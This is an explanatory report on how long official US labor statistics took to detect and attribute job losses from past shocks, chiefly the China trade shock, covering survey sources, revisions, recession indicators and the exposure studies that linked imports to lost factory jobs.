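# How long official labor statistics took to register past technological and trade shocks

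## What does it mean for labor statistics to register a shock?

Governments use labor statistics, the regular counts of jobs, workers and unemployed people, to judge the state of the labor market. In the United States, the Bureau of Labor Statistics produces most of them. The Federal Reserve watches them closely when it sets interest rates, and legislators consult them when considering whether workers need help.

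When a new technology or a surge of imports takes over work that people used to do, displacement includes both the jobs people lose and the jobs employers would otherwise have filled. According to Beech (2026), in *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence*, trade and new technology have displaced millions of American workers over the past five decades, and the country's data and policies were inadequate for responding. One large case is the surge of Chinese manufactured exports from the 1990s to about 2010, which economists call the China trade shock. Others are the offshoring of services, the automation of factories and the computerization of offices. Artificial intelligence (AI) has revived the question of how long it takes, once these shocks start to eliminate jobs, before official figures show the losses, anyone can explain them,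 and help arrives.

### Four delays

The answer depends on which delay one means. Publication delay is the time between the period a statistic describes and its first release. Federal statisticians call this "timeliness," as the Government Accountability Office, the audit agency of Congress, explains in *Federal Statistics* (2026).

Detection delay is the time until a change is large enough to stand out from normal fluctuation and from sampling error, which arises because a survey reaches only part of the population. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Situation Technical Note* gives the margin of error on the monthly change in total payroll jobs as about 122,000 either way, at 90 percent confidence. If the published figure is a gain of 50,000, the true change could plausibly be anything from a loss of 72,000 to a gain of 172,000.

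Attribution delay is the time until evidence links a visible change to its cause. Response delay is the time from then until help reaches the people affected.

Suppose 400,000 people process insurance claims, and from the first of January new software eliminates 5,000 of these jobs every month. The insurance industry's job count is published with a one-month delay and varies by as much as 40,000 over a year for other reasons. The loss exceeds that variation only at the end of September, when it reaches 45,000, and the published count shows it at the end of October. Interest rates have also risen that year, and most commentators blame them. Economists need another 18 months to find out which insurers bought the software and to show that the job losses followed it. The legislature then takes 12 months to fund retraining and open the first courses, 40 months after the losses began. By then,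 200,000 of the jobs are gone.

Instant publication would have saved one month of the 40. In real cases, researchers may start work on a hunch before the drop is clear, which shortens the total, or they may have to wait for slower and more detailed data, so the attribution delay includes a second publication delay. Some help doesn't depend on attribution. Unemployment insurance, for example, pays an eligible clerk whether software or interest rates caused the job loss. But a program for workers displaced by one particular cause has to wait until somebody has established the cause.

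### What each source counts

The establishment survey (formally the Current Employment Statistics) supplies the monthly figure for jobs gained or lost. The Bureau of Labor Statistics asks about 119,000 businesses and government agencies how many people were on their payrolls in the pay period that includes the 12th of the month. These employers account for roughly 26 percent of all nonfarm payroll jobs. The bureau normally publishes the results by industry on the first Friday of the following month. The survey leaves out farm workers, people who work in private households and the self-employed. It also counts jobs rather than people, so a nurse on two hospital payrolls is counted twice.

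The household survey (the Current Population Survey) comes out on the same day and provides the unemployment rate. Census Bureau interviewers contact about 60,000 eligible households. The survey counts anyone who did any paid work in the reference week as employed. It counts people as unemployed if they had no work, were available for it, and had either actively looked for it in the previous four weeks or were waiting to be recalled from a layoff. A displaced machinist who finds a few hours' work a week is therefore employed, and one who gives up looking is no longer counted in the labor force or the unemployment rate.

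The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages* (QCEW) covers more than 95 percent of US jobs by county and industry. It is compiled from the payroll reports that employers must file every quarter for unemployment insurance. According to the Bureau's handbook, the count is published roughly five months after the quarter ends, so a job that disappeared in January 2025 first affected the published count in September 2025. Later revisions are small, less than 0.15 percentage points. Because the count relies on insurance filings, it misses independent contractors, and it has no information on occupation.

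The Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics (OEWS) survey of employers produces yearly estimates for about 830 occupations. It excludes the self-employed. Each May and November, the government contacts a new panel of just under 190,000 establishments, and every estimate pools six panels. The May 2025 estimates combine responses going back to November 2022, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages Technical Note*. Pooling makes it possible to publish figures for small occupations in small places, but it initially understates sudden changes. If an occupation had shrunk by 30 percent early in 2025, only the last of the six panels would have reflected the decline, and with equally weighted panels the published fall would have been about 5 percent. The Bureau's *Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics Frequently Asked Questions* acknowledges that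 the method limits the data's use for tracking change over time. It also states that estimates are usually released in late March or early April, ten months or more after the May reference date. The technical note for the May 2025 estimates is dated mid-May 2026, after a government shutdown lengthened the work.

The Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey (JOLTS) measures movement into and out of jobs. Each month, some 21,000 establishments report their openings on the last business day, along with the month's hires, quits, layoffs and other separations. *Has the Recession Started?* (Michaillat and Saez, 2024) gives the example of openings for the end of November, which come out in the first week of January. Counts of openings and hires are valuable because displacement includes hiring that never happens. However, JOLTS has no breakdown by occupation, and its sample is too small to support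 much detail by industry.

Weekly claims for unemployment insurance are faster than any of these surveys, but they cover only people who file, and Beech cites an official estimate that in some years most unemployed people did not apply. The Census Bureau also links quarterly wage records, which lets researchers follow individual workers between employers. These records have a lag of four to six months, and they too omit occupations.

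None of the five main sources records whether a job ended because of new technology or trade. JOLTS comes closest, because it separates layoffs from quits, but it counts layoffs due to new software together with layoffs due to poor sales.

The quick counts sort jobs by industry, while the detailed count by occupation is slower. An industry is a group of workplaces that make similar things, and an occupation is a kind of work. A bookkeeper at a hospital belongs to health care by industry and to office work by occupation. The household survey asks about occupation every month, but Beech points out that it is difficult to narrow its results to a single occupation such as computer programmers.

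Industry figures register a trade shock reasonably well. Imported furniture competes with the furniture industry, which has its own line in the monthly figures. Bookkeeping software removes a few jobs each from hospitals, hotels and builders, so the fall may not be noticeable in any single industry. Industry figures can also show a loss of jobs when the work has only moved to a different employer. In the 1990s American manufacturers contracted out so much production work to staffing firms that it affected whether production jobs in manufacturing appeared to rise or fall, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Role of Employer Reports in Understanding Labor Markets* (2026). These people still worked in factories, but their jobs were counted in another industry.

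The official list of occupations goes out of date between revisions. It added "data scientist" only in 2018, and the next revision is due to come into use in 2028. The Bureau of Labor Statistics then needs three more years to fully incorporate a new list into its estimates, because its Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics (OEWS) survey pools three years of responses.

### Why the first figure changes

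The monthly job count is provisional when first published because many employers have not yet answered the survey when collection closes on the Monday before release. The government therefore publishes each month's figure three times, in successive months. In 2024 it had about 60 percent of responses on average by the first release and about 90 percent by the third, according to GAO. In a benchmark revision each February, it also replaces the survey's estimate for the previous March with the near-complete count from unemployment insurance records and adjusts the months on either side.

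GAO traces the estimate of job growth for July 2023 through its revisions. The figure first published, in August 2023, was 187,000. As more responses came in, it fell to 157,000 in September and rose to 236,000 in October. The annual benchmark revisions lowered it to 184,000 in February 2024 and to 148,000 in February 2025, 18 months after the first estimate and a fifth below it. Job growth was positive in every version, and the difference of 39,000 between the first and last is well within the margin of error of about 130,000 that GAO gives for the survey-based estimates. The August figure was accurate enough to show the direction of the economy, but nobody could have detected a loss of 30,000 jobs in that month's total.

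Over the past ten years, the benchmark has revised total employment up or down by an average of 0.2 percent, and by at most 0.4 percent. With about 150 million payroll jobs, the average revision is about 300,000 jobs and the largest about 600,000.

Errors of this kind may well be largest when something unusual is happening. New firms are not yet in the sample, and closed firms do not send in a form. The Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes that closed firms followed the same trend as surviving ones, which roughly offsets the missing jobs at new firms. It then corrects the remainder with a statistical model based on the past five years and some current information. This works as long as the usual relationship between openings and closures holds. If a shock shuts plants much faster than new firms open, part of the loss can stay out of the monthly figures until the benchmark. GAO mentions a similar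 worry among data users, that the estimates may miscount jobs at the start of a recession or a recovery.

### From a visible change to a cause

No survey records the cause, so researchers have to infer it, and comparing employment before and after the shock is not enough. Claudia Sahm, then an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, describes the same problem with stimulus payments in *Direct Stimulus Payments to Individuals* (2019). Governments send people money in recessions, when spending is falling anyway, so a before-and-after comparison can make the payments look ineffective. In 2001 and 2008, the tax authorities could not pay everyone at once, so they set the order by the last two digits of Social Security numbers, which are effectively random. Economists could then compare people who had been paid with people still waiting in the same month, and they found that the payments raised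 spending.

An exposure comparison applies this logic to places, industries or occupations. Suppose furniture imports surge. The researcher measures how much each county depended on furniture-making before the surge. Over the next five years, employment falls by 8 percent in heavily dependent counties and by 3 percent in otherwise similar counties that did not depend heavily on furniture-making. The researcher attributes the 3 percent to everything that affected both groups, such as a recession. The other 5 percentage points are the estimated effect of the imports.

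Furniture factories are not distributed randomly across counties, though, and most arguments over such studies begin with this problem. The estimate is right only if the two groups of counties would have followed the same trend without the imports. If furniture towns were already declining because their factories were old, the estimate wrongly counts that decline as an effect of imports. Researchers check whether the groups followed the same trend in earlier years, which helps but cannot prove that they would have continued to do so.

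The method also measures a difference between groups, not a national total. If laid-off furniture workers spend less on goods from the other counties, those counties lose business too, and the comparison understates the damage. If some of the furniture workers' jobs have moved to the other counties, the comparison overstates the damage.

For trade, the Congressional Research Service summarizes analyses that relate import growth in each industry to its employment. These analyses associate imports from China with the loss of about 76,000 US manufacturing jobs a year from 2004 through 2011. No survey could have supplied that number directly. Estimating it required detailed job counts from before the shock, a measure of exposure to imports that did not depend on employment outcomes, and enough time for employment in more and less exposed industries to diverge. Each requirement adds to the attribution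 delay.

### How quickly recessions are recognized

Recessions are a useful yardstick because they are about the easiest shocks for labor statistics to register. They are steep and reach most of the economy at once. In the United States, their quasi-official dates come from a committee of economists at the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organization. The committee looks for a significant decline in activity that spreads across the economy and lasts more than a few months. According to NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure*, it waits to announce a date until there is no doubt and the usual data revisions have come in. Since 1980, it has announced the economy's peaks, after which recessions begin, 4 to 12 months late, and its low points, when recessions end, 8 to 21 months late. The recession that followed the July 1990 peak and the short one of 2020 were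 both over by the time the committee announced that they had begun.

The Sahm rule is much faster. Sahm proposed it as a trigger for automatic payments to households, so that money could go out without waiting for Congress to agree on a new program. It works in three steps:

1. Take the average unemployment rate of the latest three months.
2. Subtract the lowest such average of the previous 12 months.
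3. If the result is 0.50 percentage points or more, a recession has probably begun.

For instance, the rule is triggered if unemployment has averaged 4.2 percent over the last three months and its lowest three-month average in the preceding year was 3.7 percent.

The table lists the committee's announcements alongside the months in which the rule would have given its signal, as Sahm calculated from the data available at the time. The numbers in brackets are months from the peak.

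| Peak | NBER announcement | Sahm rule signal |
|---|---|---|
| January 1980 | June 1980 (5) | April 1980 (3) |
| July 1981 | January 1982 (6) | November 1981 (4) |
| July 1990 | April 1991 (9) | November 1990 (4) |
| March 2001 | November 2001 (8) | June 2001 (3) |
| December 2007 | December 2008 (12) | April 2008 (4) |

Estimates of the average delay vary with the method. Michaillat and Saez put it at 2.1 months for the nine recessions since 1960, counting from the month after the peak and using unrounded unemployment rates. *Learning to Detect Recessions from Pseudo-out-of-sample Tests* (2025) quotes a later estimate of 2.7 months on average and 7 months at most.

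A lower threshold would give an earlier signal but more false alarms. With unemployment alone, the threshold can't be lowered much, since the indicator touched 0.5 in June 2003, when there was no recession. Michaillat and Saez added job vacancies to their rule, which requires unemployment to rise and vacancies to fall together. Chance blips in the two series rarely coincide, so the rule could use a lower threshold of 0.3 points, which cut the average delay to 0.8 months.

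Sahm's *Real-time Sahm Rule Recession Indicator* reached 0.53 in July 2024. Michaillat and Saez, whose own rule had been triggered that spring, put the probability of a recession at 48 percent on August data. Both rules appear to have given a false alarm, since the NBER's list, last revised in October 2025, still had February 2020 as its latest peak, and Sahm's indicator was down to 0.07 by June 2026. *Recession Detection in Japan using Labor Market Data* (2026) finds that the Sahm rule also performs poorly on Japanese data.

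The rule has a more basic limitation for detecting displacement, which is that it looks back only a year and so can miss a slow rise in unemployment. In a labor force of about 170 million, the half-point increase needed to trigger it is some 850,000 people. If unemployment rose by 0.4 points a year for five years, the total increase would be 2 points, or more than three million people, but the rule would never be triggered.

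## When did the China trade shock appear in the data, and when was it recognized?

Monthly industry figures recorded the job losses from the China trade shock within weeks, but convincing evidence that China had caused many of them took roughly another ten years to appear.

### The surge in imports and the fall in factory jobs

The shock has no agreed starting date. *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2021) places its start in 1992, when China's leader Deng Xiaoping extended his market reforms to foreign trade and investment, and its peak around 2010, when China's share of the American market stopped growing. Few people had expected it. In 1989 the *Wall Street Journal* listed China among the countries whose economies it expected to lag over the next 25 years (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2016, *The China Shock*).

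According to Pierce and Schott (2016), in *The Surprisingly Swift Decline of US Manufacturing Employment*, the United States had charged China its ordinary low tariffs since 1980, but only under a waiver that had to be renewed every year. In October 2000 Congress made the low rates permanent, a status called permanent normal trade relations. China joined the World Trade Organization (WTO) in December 2001, and the permanent status took effect a few weeks later.

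The import figures below come from *The China Syndrome* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2013). The job counts, which are based on Census Bureau records, come from *Import Competition and the Great US Employment Sag of the 2000s* (Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, 2016).

| Year | US imports from China (billions of 2007 dollars) | US manufacturing jobs (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 26 | 17.0 |
| 2000 | 122 | 17.1 |
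| 2007 | 330 | 13.9 |

By 2011, only 11.4 million manufacturing jobs were left.

The 2013 paper estimates that Chinese competition eliminated 548,000 factory jobs between 1990 and 2000, as imports from China more than quadrupled. The total number of factory jobs stayed level in the 1990s. If the estimate is right, growth elsewhere in manufacturing made up for the loss, so the national total did not show it.

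The decline in factory employment was obvious after 2000. Employment had fluctuated around 18 million since 1965, but fell by 18 percent between March 2001 and March 2007. The establishment survey's first estimate of factory jobs lost in June 2001 was available that July.

The drop in manufacturing jobs was hard to recognize as unusual because a recession began in March 2001, and factories lay people off in every recession. In the 1970s and 1980s, the share of working-age people employed in manufacturing rose again when the economy recovered. This time it kept falling, which nobody could observe until the recovery was a year or two old. Detection therefore took two to three years, although the data were published within a few weeks.

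The timing of the losses also pointed away from China, and someone reading only the national figures could reasonably have blamed the business cycle. In *Comments and Discussion*, a response to the 2021 paper, Bertrand finds in Bureau of Labor Statistics data that factory jobs disappeared in two bursts, one around the 2001 recession and the other in the Great Recession that began at the end of 2007. The number of factory jobs hardly changed between 2003 and the second burst, while Chinese imports rose smoothly throughout the decade. Much of the first burst also came before China entered the WTO in December 2001.

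### Why few economists suspected China

By around 2000, most economists who studied the question had concluded that trade did little harm to American workers. They had some good reasons. Manufacturing's share of employment had been shrinking since 1944, long before China exported much. Wage inequality had grown fastest in the 1980s, after the big increase in trade relative to the economy in the 1970s. Low-income countries supplied only 9 percent of US manufacturing imports in 1991, too little to do much damage. Many economists attributed manufacturing's shrinking share of employment and the rise in wage inequality to technology and rising productivity instead.

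They also expected any losses to be spread widely. If a furniture factory closed in Hickory, North Carolina, its workers would look for jobs in other industries and cities, slightly lowering the pay of less-educated workers everywhere. On this view, the former furniture workers would end up hardly worse off than service workers in Houston or Miami, so there was little point in looking for damage in particular towns.

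Some people did warn of the shock. According to Pierce and Schott, researchers for a congressional commission counted more than eighty companies that announced between October 2000 and April 2001 that they were moving production to China. The monthly number rose from two to nineteen. During the 2000s, the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank close to the trade unions, published estimates of the jobs lost to trade with China. It calculated these by converting the trade deficit into the number of workers who would have been needed to make the goods in the United States.

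That conversion assumes that American factories would otherwise have made the goods. A retailer that could not buy Chinese toys might have bought Mexican ones, or sold fewer toys. Economists who doubted the assumption would not be persuaded without a comparison between more and less exposed workers. The resulting estimates were not necessarily far off, though. *When Did the China Shock End?* (2018), a Council on Foreign Relations blog post, applies a similar rule of thumb to the change in the trade balance and estimates a loss of about a million manufacturing jobs, in the same range as more elaborate studies.

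In 2006 the economists Andrew Bernard, Bradford Jensen and Peter Schott found that between 1977 and 1997, American plants facing more competition from low-wage countries grew more slowly and were more likely to close. But their data ended before the steep fall in factory jobs and grouped China with other low-wage countries. Their study also followed plants, so it could not show whether displaced workers soon found other jobs or what happened to the surrounding towns.

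### How Autor, Dorn and Hanson measured exposure

*The China Syndrome* is an exposure comparison between local labor markets. Its measure of exposure takes four steps:

1. Divide the mainland United States into 722 commuting zones, which are groups of counties where people both live and work.
2. For each of 397 manufacturing industries, calculate how much US imports from China grew over the period.
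3. Allocate that growth to the zones in proportion to their shares of the industry's national employment at the start.
4. Add up the amounts for each zone and divide by its number of workers.

In symbols, the exposure of zone *i* is

Σⱼ (*L*ᵢⱼ / *L*ⱼ) × (Δ*M*ⱼ / *L*ᵢ)

where *L*ᵢⱼ is the zone's employment in industry *j*, *L*ⱼ is the industry's national employment, Δ*M*ⱼ is the growth in Chinese imports and *L*ᵢ is the zone's total employment.

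If imports of Chinese furniture grow by $10 billion, a zone with 100,000 workers and 2 percent of the country's furniture jobs is allocated $200 million of that growth, or $2,000 per worker. In the median zone, the actual increase per worker was $890 in the 1990s and $2,110 in 2000–2007, with both periods scaled to ten years. Among large zones, San Jose and Providence were the most exposed, and Washington, New Orleans and Orlando the least. Differences in exposure depended more on what a zone's factories made than on manufacturing's share of local employment, which explains less than a quarter of them.

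Relating this measure directly to job losses would have been misleading, because imports also rise when American demand does. In a housing boom, for example, Americans buy more furniture of every kind, so imports rise while domestic factories are hiring, which makes imports look harmless or even helpful. The researchers therefore wanted to isolate the growth in imports that came from changes inside China, such as better technology and the end of central planning.

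They solved this by predicting each zone's exposure from Chinese sales to eight other rich countries: Australia, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Japan, New Zealand, Spain and Switzerland. If Chinese furniture sold better in Germany and Japan at the same time as in the United States, the most likely reason was that Chinese furniture makers had become more competitive. Economists call an outside variable used in this way an instrument. The prediction also used local employment from ten years earlier, in case some factory owners had already cut jobs because they expected Chinese competition.

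With the instrument, an extra $1,000 of imports per worker was associated with a fall of 0.60 percentage points in the share of working-age people employed in manufacturing, more than three times the 0.17-point fall estimated without it.

The method has two main weak points. If demand for the same goods boomed in all the rich countries at once, the instrument would pick up some of that demand and understate the harm. When the researchers dropped computers, where such a boom seemed likely, the estimated fall rose to 0.68 points. A more serious possibility is that automation was hitting the same industries across the rich world, and that the study attributed some of automation's effects to China. The researchers conceded that they could not rule this out. They adjusted for the share of each zone's jobs in routine tasks, which are the easiest to automate, but Bertrand doubts that such adjustments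 capture the whole effect of technology.

They also checked whether the zones that later faced the most Chinese competition were already declining. In the 1970s these zones kept factory jobs somewhat better than others did, and in the 1980s there was no clear difference. The study's results are therefore unlikely to reflect only the long decline of old industrial towns. The check is less useful for ruling out the effects of automation that arrived in the 1990s, along with the imports.

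### Where the displaced workers went

The study found no significant effect of imports on a zone's population, although economists had expected displaced workers to move away or change industries. Employment outside manufacturing did not rise, and an extra $1,000 of imports per worker lowered pay in those jobs by about 0.8 percent.

Most of the fall in employment was not counted as unemployment either. For every $1,000 of imports per worker, the share of working-age people with a job fell by 0.77 percentage points. The share who were unemployed rose by only 0.22 points, and the share outside the labor force rose by the other 0.55.

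This helps explain why the shock showed up so little in the national unemployment rate, which was 4.0 percent in 2000, the lowest since 1969, and back below 5 percent by 2006. Autor and colleagues estimate that Chinese competition eliminated 982,000 factory jobs between 2000 and 2007. At the ratio of added unemployment to lost factory jobs that they found locally, about 360,000 more people would have been unemployed, raising the national rate by about a quarter of a percentage point over seven years. The Sahm rule signals a recession only when the rate rises twice that much within about a year.

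National averages also hid the local damage. If a zone with 150,000 jobs loses a tenth of them, the loss soon affects local shops and schools, but it reduces national employment of 130 million by only about 0.01 percent. Government agencies published employment and unemployment figures for local areas, but someone still had to link the figures for hundreds of areas to the imports that competed with their products.

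Employment growth slowed from 2.6 percent a year in 1991–2000 to 0.9 percent in 2000–2007. Acemoglu and colleagues describe this weakness as widely recognized but poorly understood.

### Evidence from a change in tariffs

Pierce and Schott focused on the permanent tariff status that Congress granted China in 2000. It removed the risk that tariffs on Chinese goods would jump, though it did not lower the rates they actually faced. If Congress had refused to renew China's earlier waiver in any year, Chinese goods would have faced rates dating from the Smoot-Hawley Tariff Act of 1930. A representative of Mattel, the toy maker, told Congress that the rate on toys would have been 70 percent, with catastrophic consequences for American toy companies. While that risk existed, companies had reason to put off building a factory in China or committing to a Chinese supplier.

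The possible tariff increase differed between industries. Pierce and Schott measured it as the gap between the 1930-era rate, which averaged 37 percent in 1999, and the ordinary rate, which averaged 4 percent. They then compared employment in industries with large and small gaps, before and after 2001. Most of the variation in the gaps came from rates that Congress had set seventy years earlier, so industries in trouble around 2000 could hardly have influenced it.

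An industry at the 75th percentile of tariff threat lost about 8 percent more of its employment than one at the 25th. When the researchers estimated the relationship separately for each year, they found nothing significant through 2001, but the gap widened after that. They found no such pattern in the European Union, which had given China the equivalent of permanent status in 1980. This is strong evidence on timing. It also answers part of Bertrand's objection, because an ordinary recession would not be expected to concentrate job losses in the industries with the largest tariff threats in the United States but not in the European Union.

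It doesn't show that US policy was the main cause of the import surge. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that favors free trade, cites research by Kyle Handley and Nuno Limão that credits the end of tariff uncertainty with about a third of the growth in China's exports to the United States in 2000–2005. Other research Cato cites gives more weight to China's cuts to its own tariffs, which made imported parts cheaper for Chinese exporters.

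### When the finding reached economists and politicians

Both studies were in circulation by 2012. *The China Syndrome* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2012), the commuting-zone study, appeared in draft in August 2011 and as an NBER working paper the following year. Pierce and Schott (2012) circulated a preliminary draft of *The Surprisingly Swift Decline of U.S. Manufacturing Employment* in October 2012. The *American Economic Review* published *The China Syndrome* in October 2013 and Pierce and Schott's paper in July 2016.

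Changes to the abstract of a third paper, *Import Competition and the Great US Employment Sag of the 2000s*, by Acemoglu and his co-authors, give an idea of how quickly opinion moved. The draft abstract, reproduced in a 2013 post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, calls Chinese competition an "under-appreciated force." That phrase was no longer in the abstract when the article was published in January 2016.

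By then the subject was also political. Donald Trump attacked China over trade in his presidential campaign that spring, and LaRose (2016), in *Was China Behind a Manufacturing Decline?*, observed that many politicians and pundits blamed trade agreements for the loss of factory jobs. The Trump administration later cited the research to support its tariffs. *The China Shock*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, argues that Washington has since treated one side of a continuing academic debate as settled. The researchers whose work the administration cited didn't conclude that tariffs would help. In 2021 they wrote that few economists would see their results as a case for protection.

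The shock was recognized after the import surge had ended, but its effects continued long afterward. The 2021 paper follows the same commuting zones to 2019. Manufacturing employment in the exposed zones kept falling after Chinese imports leveled off, and employment rates and incomes there were still depressed in 2019. About 86 percent of the loss in manufacturing employment translated into lower overall employment. Only immigrants and native-born adults aged 25 to 39 moved away in noticeable numbers.

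The damage lasted longest in places with few college graduates and a narrow range of industries. Even on a generous estimate of how much cheap imports saved consumers, 82 of the 722 zones, with 6.3 percent of the population, ended up with lower real incomes, according to *The China Shock and Its Enduring Effects*, a summary from SCCEI, a Stanford research center.

Some of this may have causes other than the China shock, which ended in 2010. Bertrand points out that the zones most exposed to China also tended to suffer more in the Great Recession, which made it harder to find work or to sell a house and leave. Some zones may also have faced new competition from Vietnam and its neighbors after Chinese imports stopped growing.

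### How many jobs did China cost?

Estimates range from more than two million jobs lost to none at all on balance. Much of the spread comes from counting different things.

Acemoglu and colleagues show this in one paper. They first compared industries nationwide. They estimate that American manufacturers would have lost 560,000 fewer jobs by 2011 if China's share of the US market had not grown after 1999. This is about a tenth of the actual decline, and it covers only industries that competed directly with Chinese goods.

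When a furniture factory closes, however, its suppliers of timber, machinery and transport lose a customer, and so do their own suppliers. Including those links raises the estimate to 985,000 jobs in manufacturing and 1.98 million in the economy as a whole. The researchers then analyzed commuting zones instead, to include the lost spending of laid-off workers and any offsetting local hiring, and estimated 2.4 million. The often-quoted range of 2.0 to 2.4 million jobs therefore includes large losses outside manufacturing, which many people who repeat it overlook.

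The 2013 study estimated that 1.53 million manufacturing jobs were lost to Chinese import competition between 1990 and 2007. Its raw results implied that Chinese imports explained 44 percent of the decline in manufacturing employment relative to the working-age population. The researchers reduced this to 21 percent because they attributed only 48 percent of the variation in import growth to changes in China's ability to supply goods. Without that adjustment, the estimated job loss would have been about three million.

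A deeper problem is that all exposure comparisons measure differences between groups rather than a national total. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI) makes this its central criticism, and the 2021 paper acknowledges the limitation. To estimate a national total from local differences, the researchers have to assume that the least exposed places neither gained nor lost from the same imports.

Two research teams, whose work CSIS summarizes, dispute that assumption. Using confidential Census Bureau data, Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors agreed that imports destroyed many factory jobs before 2010, particularly in areas with few graduates, but found that new service jobs, largely on the coasts, made up for the loss. Many of these jobs were at the same multinational companies that had moved production abroad. Zhi Wang and his co-authors also took into account how American firms benefited from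 cheaper Chinese parts. For 2000–2007, they estimate that trade with China raised employment by 1.27 percent in the average region.

The Cato Institute gives further reasons for a lower figure, citing a review that attributes about 15 percent of the factory jobs lost in 2000–2007 to Chinese competition. That share of the 3.2 million lost jobs in the Census count is about 480,000, half of Autor and colleagues' figure for those years. Cato also argues that Chinese goods mostly replaced imports from elsewhere in Asia, since Asia's total share of US imports hardly changed.

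That last argument depends on the choice of years. CFR finds that between 2002 and 2007, when imports from China were rising fast, manufactured imports from the rest of the world were flat relative to the size of the US economy. The argument is also hard to reconcile with the local evidence. If Americans had merely switched from Korean to Chinese televisions, there would be no obvious reason for employment to fall in the American towns whose factories competed with Chinese goods.

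Cato's claim that nobody attributes most of the lost factory jobs to China is weaker. The 2021 paper estimates that Chinese competition accounted for 55 percent of the fall in manufacturing employment relative to population between 2000 and 2019.

On balance, there is strong evidence that Chinese competition eliminated many factory jobs and did lasting harm to the places that depended on them. Even researchers who find no net national job loss agree about the factory jobs. The net effect on national employment remains uncertain because it depends on gains in other places, which comparisons based on exposure to Chinese imports measure poorly.

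### The delay in years

The table gives the number of calendar years from three possible starting points to four possible dates of recognition.

| Start | Plant-level study (2006) | Working papers (2012) | First journal article (2013) | Later articles and political attention (2016) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China opens to trade (1992) | 14 | 20 | 21 | 24 |
| Congress makes low tariffs permanent (2000) | 6 | 12 | 13 | 16 |
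| China joins the WTO and factory jobs fall steeply (2001) | 5 | 11 | 12 | 15 |

The most reasonable estimate is that it took 11 years to attribute the visible job losses to trade with China, from 2001 to 2012, when both the commuting-zone study and the tariff study were available. Counting only to the first draft of *The China Syndrome* gives 10 years. Starting in 1992 is too early, because the national total was no cause for concern for most of the following decade. Ending with the 2006 study is also too early, because none of its data came from the years of steep decline. If the cause is established only when economists agree on the size of the effect, the delay has passed twenty years and is still growing.

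Slow data account for only part of the 11 years. Autor and colleagues took their final observations from household surveys conducted from 2006 through 2008, and their first draft appeared nearly three years after those surveys ended. They may not have needed to wait for the surveys either. In Pierce and Schott's year-by-year estimates, employment in the industries that had faced the largest tariff threats drops relative to other industries soon after 2001. The tariff schedules were already public when Congress voted, and the QCEW's job counts by industry came out within months.

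An economist who asked the right question could therefore have made a first version of the comparison in 2003 or 2004. The result would have been open to doubt, because two or three years of data were too few to easily separate the effect of imports from those of the recession and the collapse of the technology boom. But it would have been available while Chinese imports were growing rapidly, and before most of the losses that the later studies attribute to them.

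## Why was the loss of factory jobs first put down to productivity?

In early 2004, about when more and less exposed industries could first be compared, government economists studied the loss of factory jobs. They mostly blamed the recession and rising productivity (output per hour of work), and concluded that China had little to do with it. The official statistics seemed to support these conclusions, partly because they made most American factories look more productive than they were.

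### The official diagnosis in 2004

The Council of Economic Advisers' *Economic Report of the President* (2004) traced the severity of the recent slump in factory jobs largely to weak business investment and exports. Factories make nearly all business equipment, so they suffer more than other employers when companies stop buying it. The report attributed the decline over the previous half-century to productivity growth and a shift in spending toward services, and gave trade only a small role.

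They illustrated this with two hypothetical calculations. If factory productivity had stayed at its 1970 level, making the goods that American factories produced in 2000 would have required a third of all nonfarm workers, instead of the actual 13 percent. If the United States had exported as many manufactured goods as it imported in 2000, the share would have been 14 percent. But each percentage point represented about 1.35 million jobs, and both calculations ended in 2000, before the steep losses began. The productivity calculation also assumed that Americans would have bought as many goods at the much higher prices that 1970 productivity would have caused.

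The advisers concluded that China was not to blame, partly because most of the lost jobs were in industries that faced little Chinese competition. Transportation equipment accounted for 12 percent of the factory jobs lost since January 2000, but imports from China equaled only 0.4 percent of that industry's US output. This argument was somewhat persuasive for 2000–2003, when investment and exports had slumped. But it left out how fast imports were growing and the effect on suppliers whose customers had closed.

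Like the Cato Institute, they also argued that Chinese goods were mostly replacing goods from elsewhere in Asia. According to the Congressional Budget Office's *What Accounts for the Decline in Manufacturing Employment?* (2004), China's share of US imports rose from 5 to 12 percent between 1992 and 2003, while the share from other Pacific Rim countries fell from 34 to 21 percent. Their combined share fell from 39 to 33 percent. But imports from a region can grow even as its share falls. If total US imports doubled, for example, a region whose share fell from 39 to 33 percent would still sell about 70 percent more.

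The Congressional Budget Office published its brief that February, when factories had lost 3.0 million jobs since July 2000. It expected some of those jobs to return as the economy recovered, but not all, mainly because factory productivity had grown by 3.3 percent a year since 1979, against 2.0 percent for nonfarm businesses as a whole. The Congressional Research Service's *Deindustrialization of the U.S. Economy*, published that spring, also concluded that productivity affected factory employment far more than trade deficits did.

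Policy advice followed from this diagnosis. In the speech *U.S. Manufacturing*, Forbes (2004), a member of the Council of Economic Advisers, opposed a proposed 27.5 percent tariff on Chinese goods, arguing that Americans would import from other low-cost countries instead. Forbes called for faster growth, permanent tax cuts and more trade agreements.

Outside the government, estimates for similar periods differed widely. The economists Martin Baily and Robert Lawrence attributed only 12 percent of the factory jobs lost in 2000–2003, or 314,000, to trade. They calculated that weak exports had eliminated 742,000 jobs but imports had offset 429,000 of these. The Economic Policy Institute objected that this odd result depended on their choice of baseline. The institute itself attributed about 58 percent of the jobs lost between 1998 and 2003 to the trade deficit in manufactured goods.

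### Why the arithmetic pointed to productivity

The productivity explanation rests on a simple identity. Employment equals output divided by output per worker, so for small changes:

growth in jobs = growth in output − growth in output per worker

Suppose output grows by 3 percent a year both in manufacturing and in the private sector as a whole. Private employment grows by 2 percent a year, while factory employment shrinks by 0.5 percent. Since output grows equally fast in both, the whole 2.5-point difference in employment growth must come from faster productivity growth in factories.

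In official figures, inflation-adjusted manufacturing output grew 97 percent as fast as private-sector output from 1979 to 2000 (Houseman 2018, *Understanding the Decline of U.S. Manufacturing Employment*). Many economists and journalists therefore attributed the relative decline in factory jobs to productivity growth, which they assumed came from automation.

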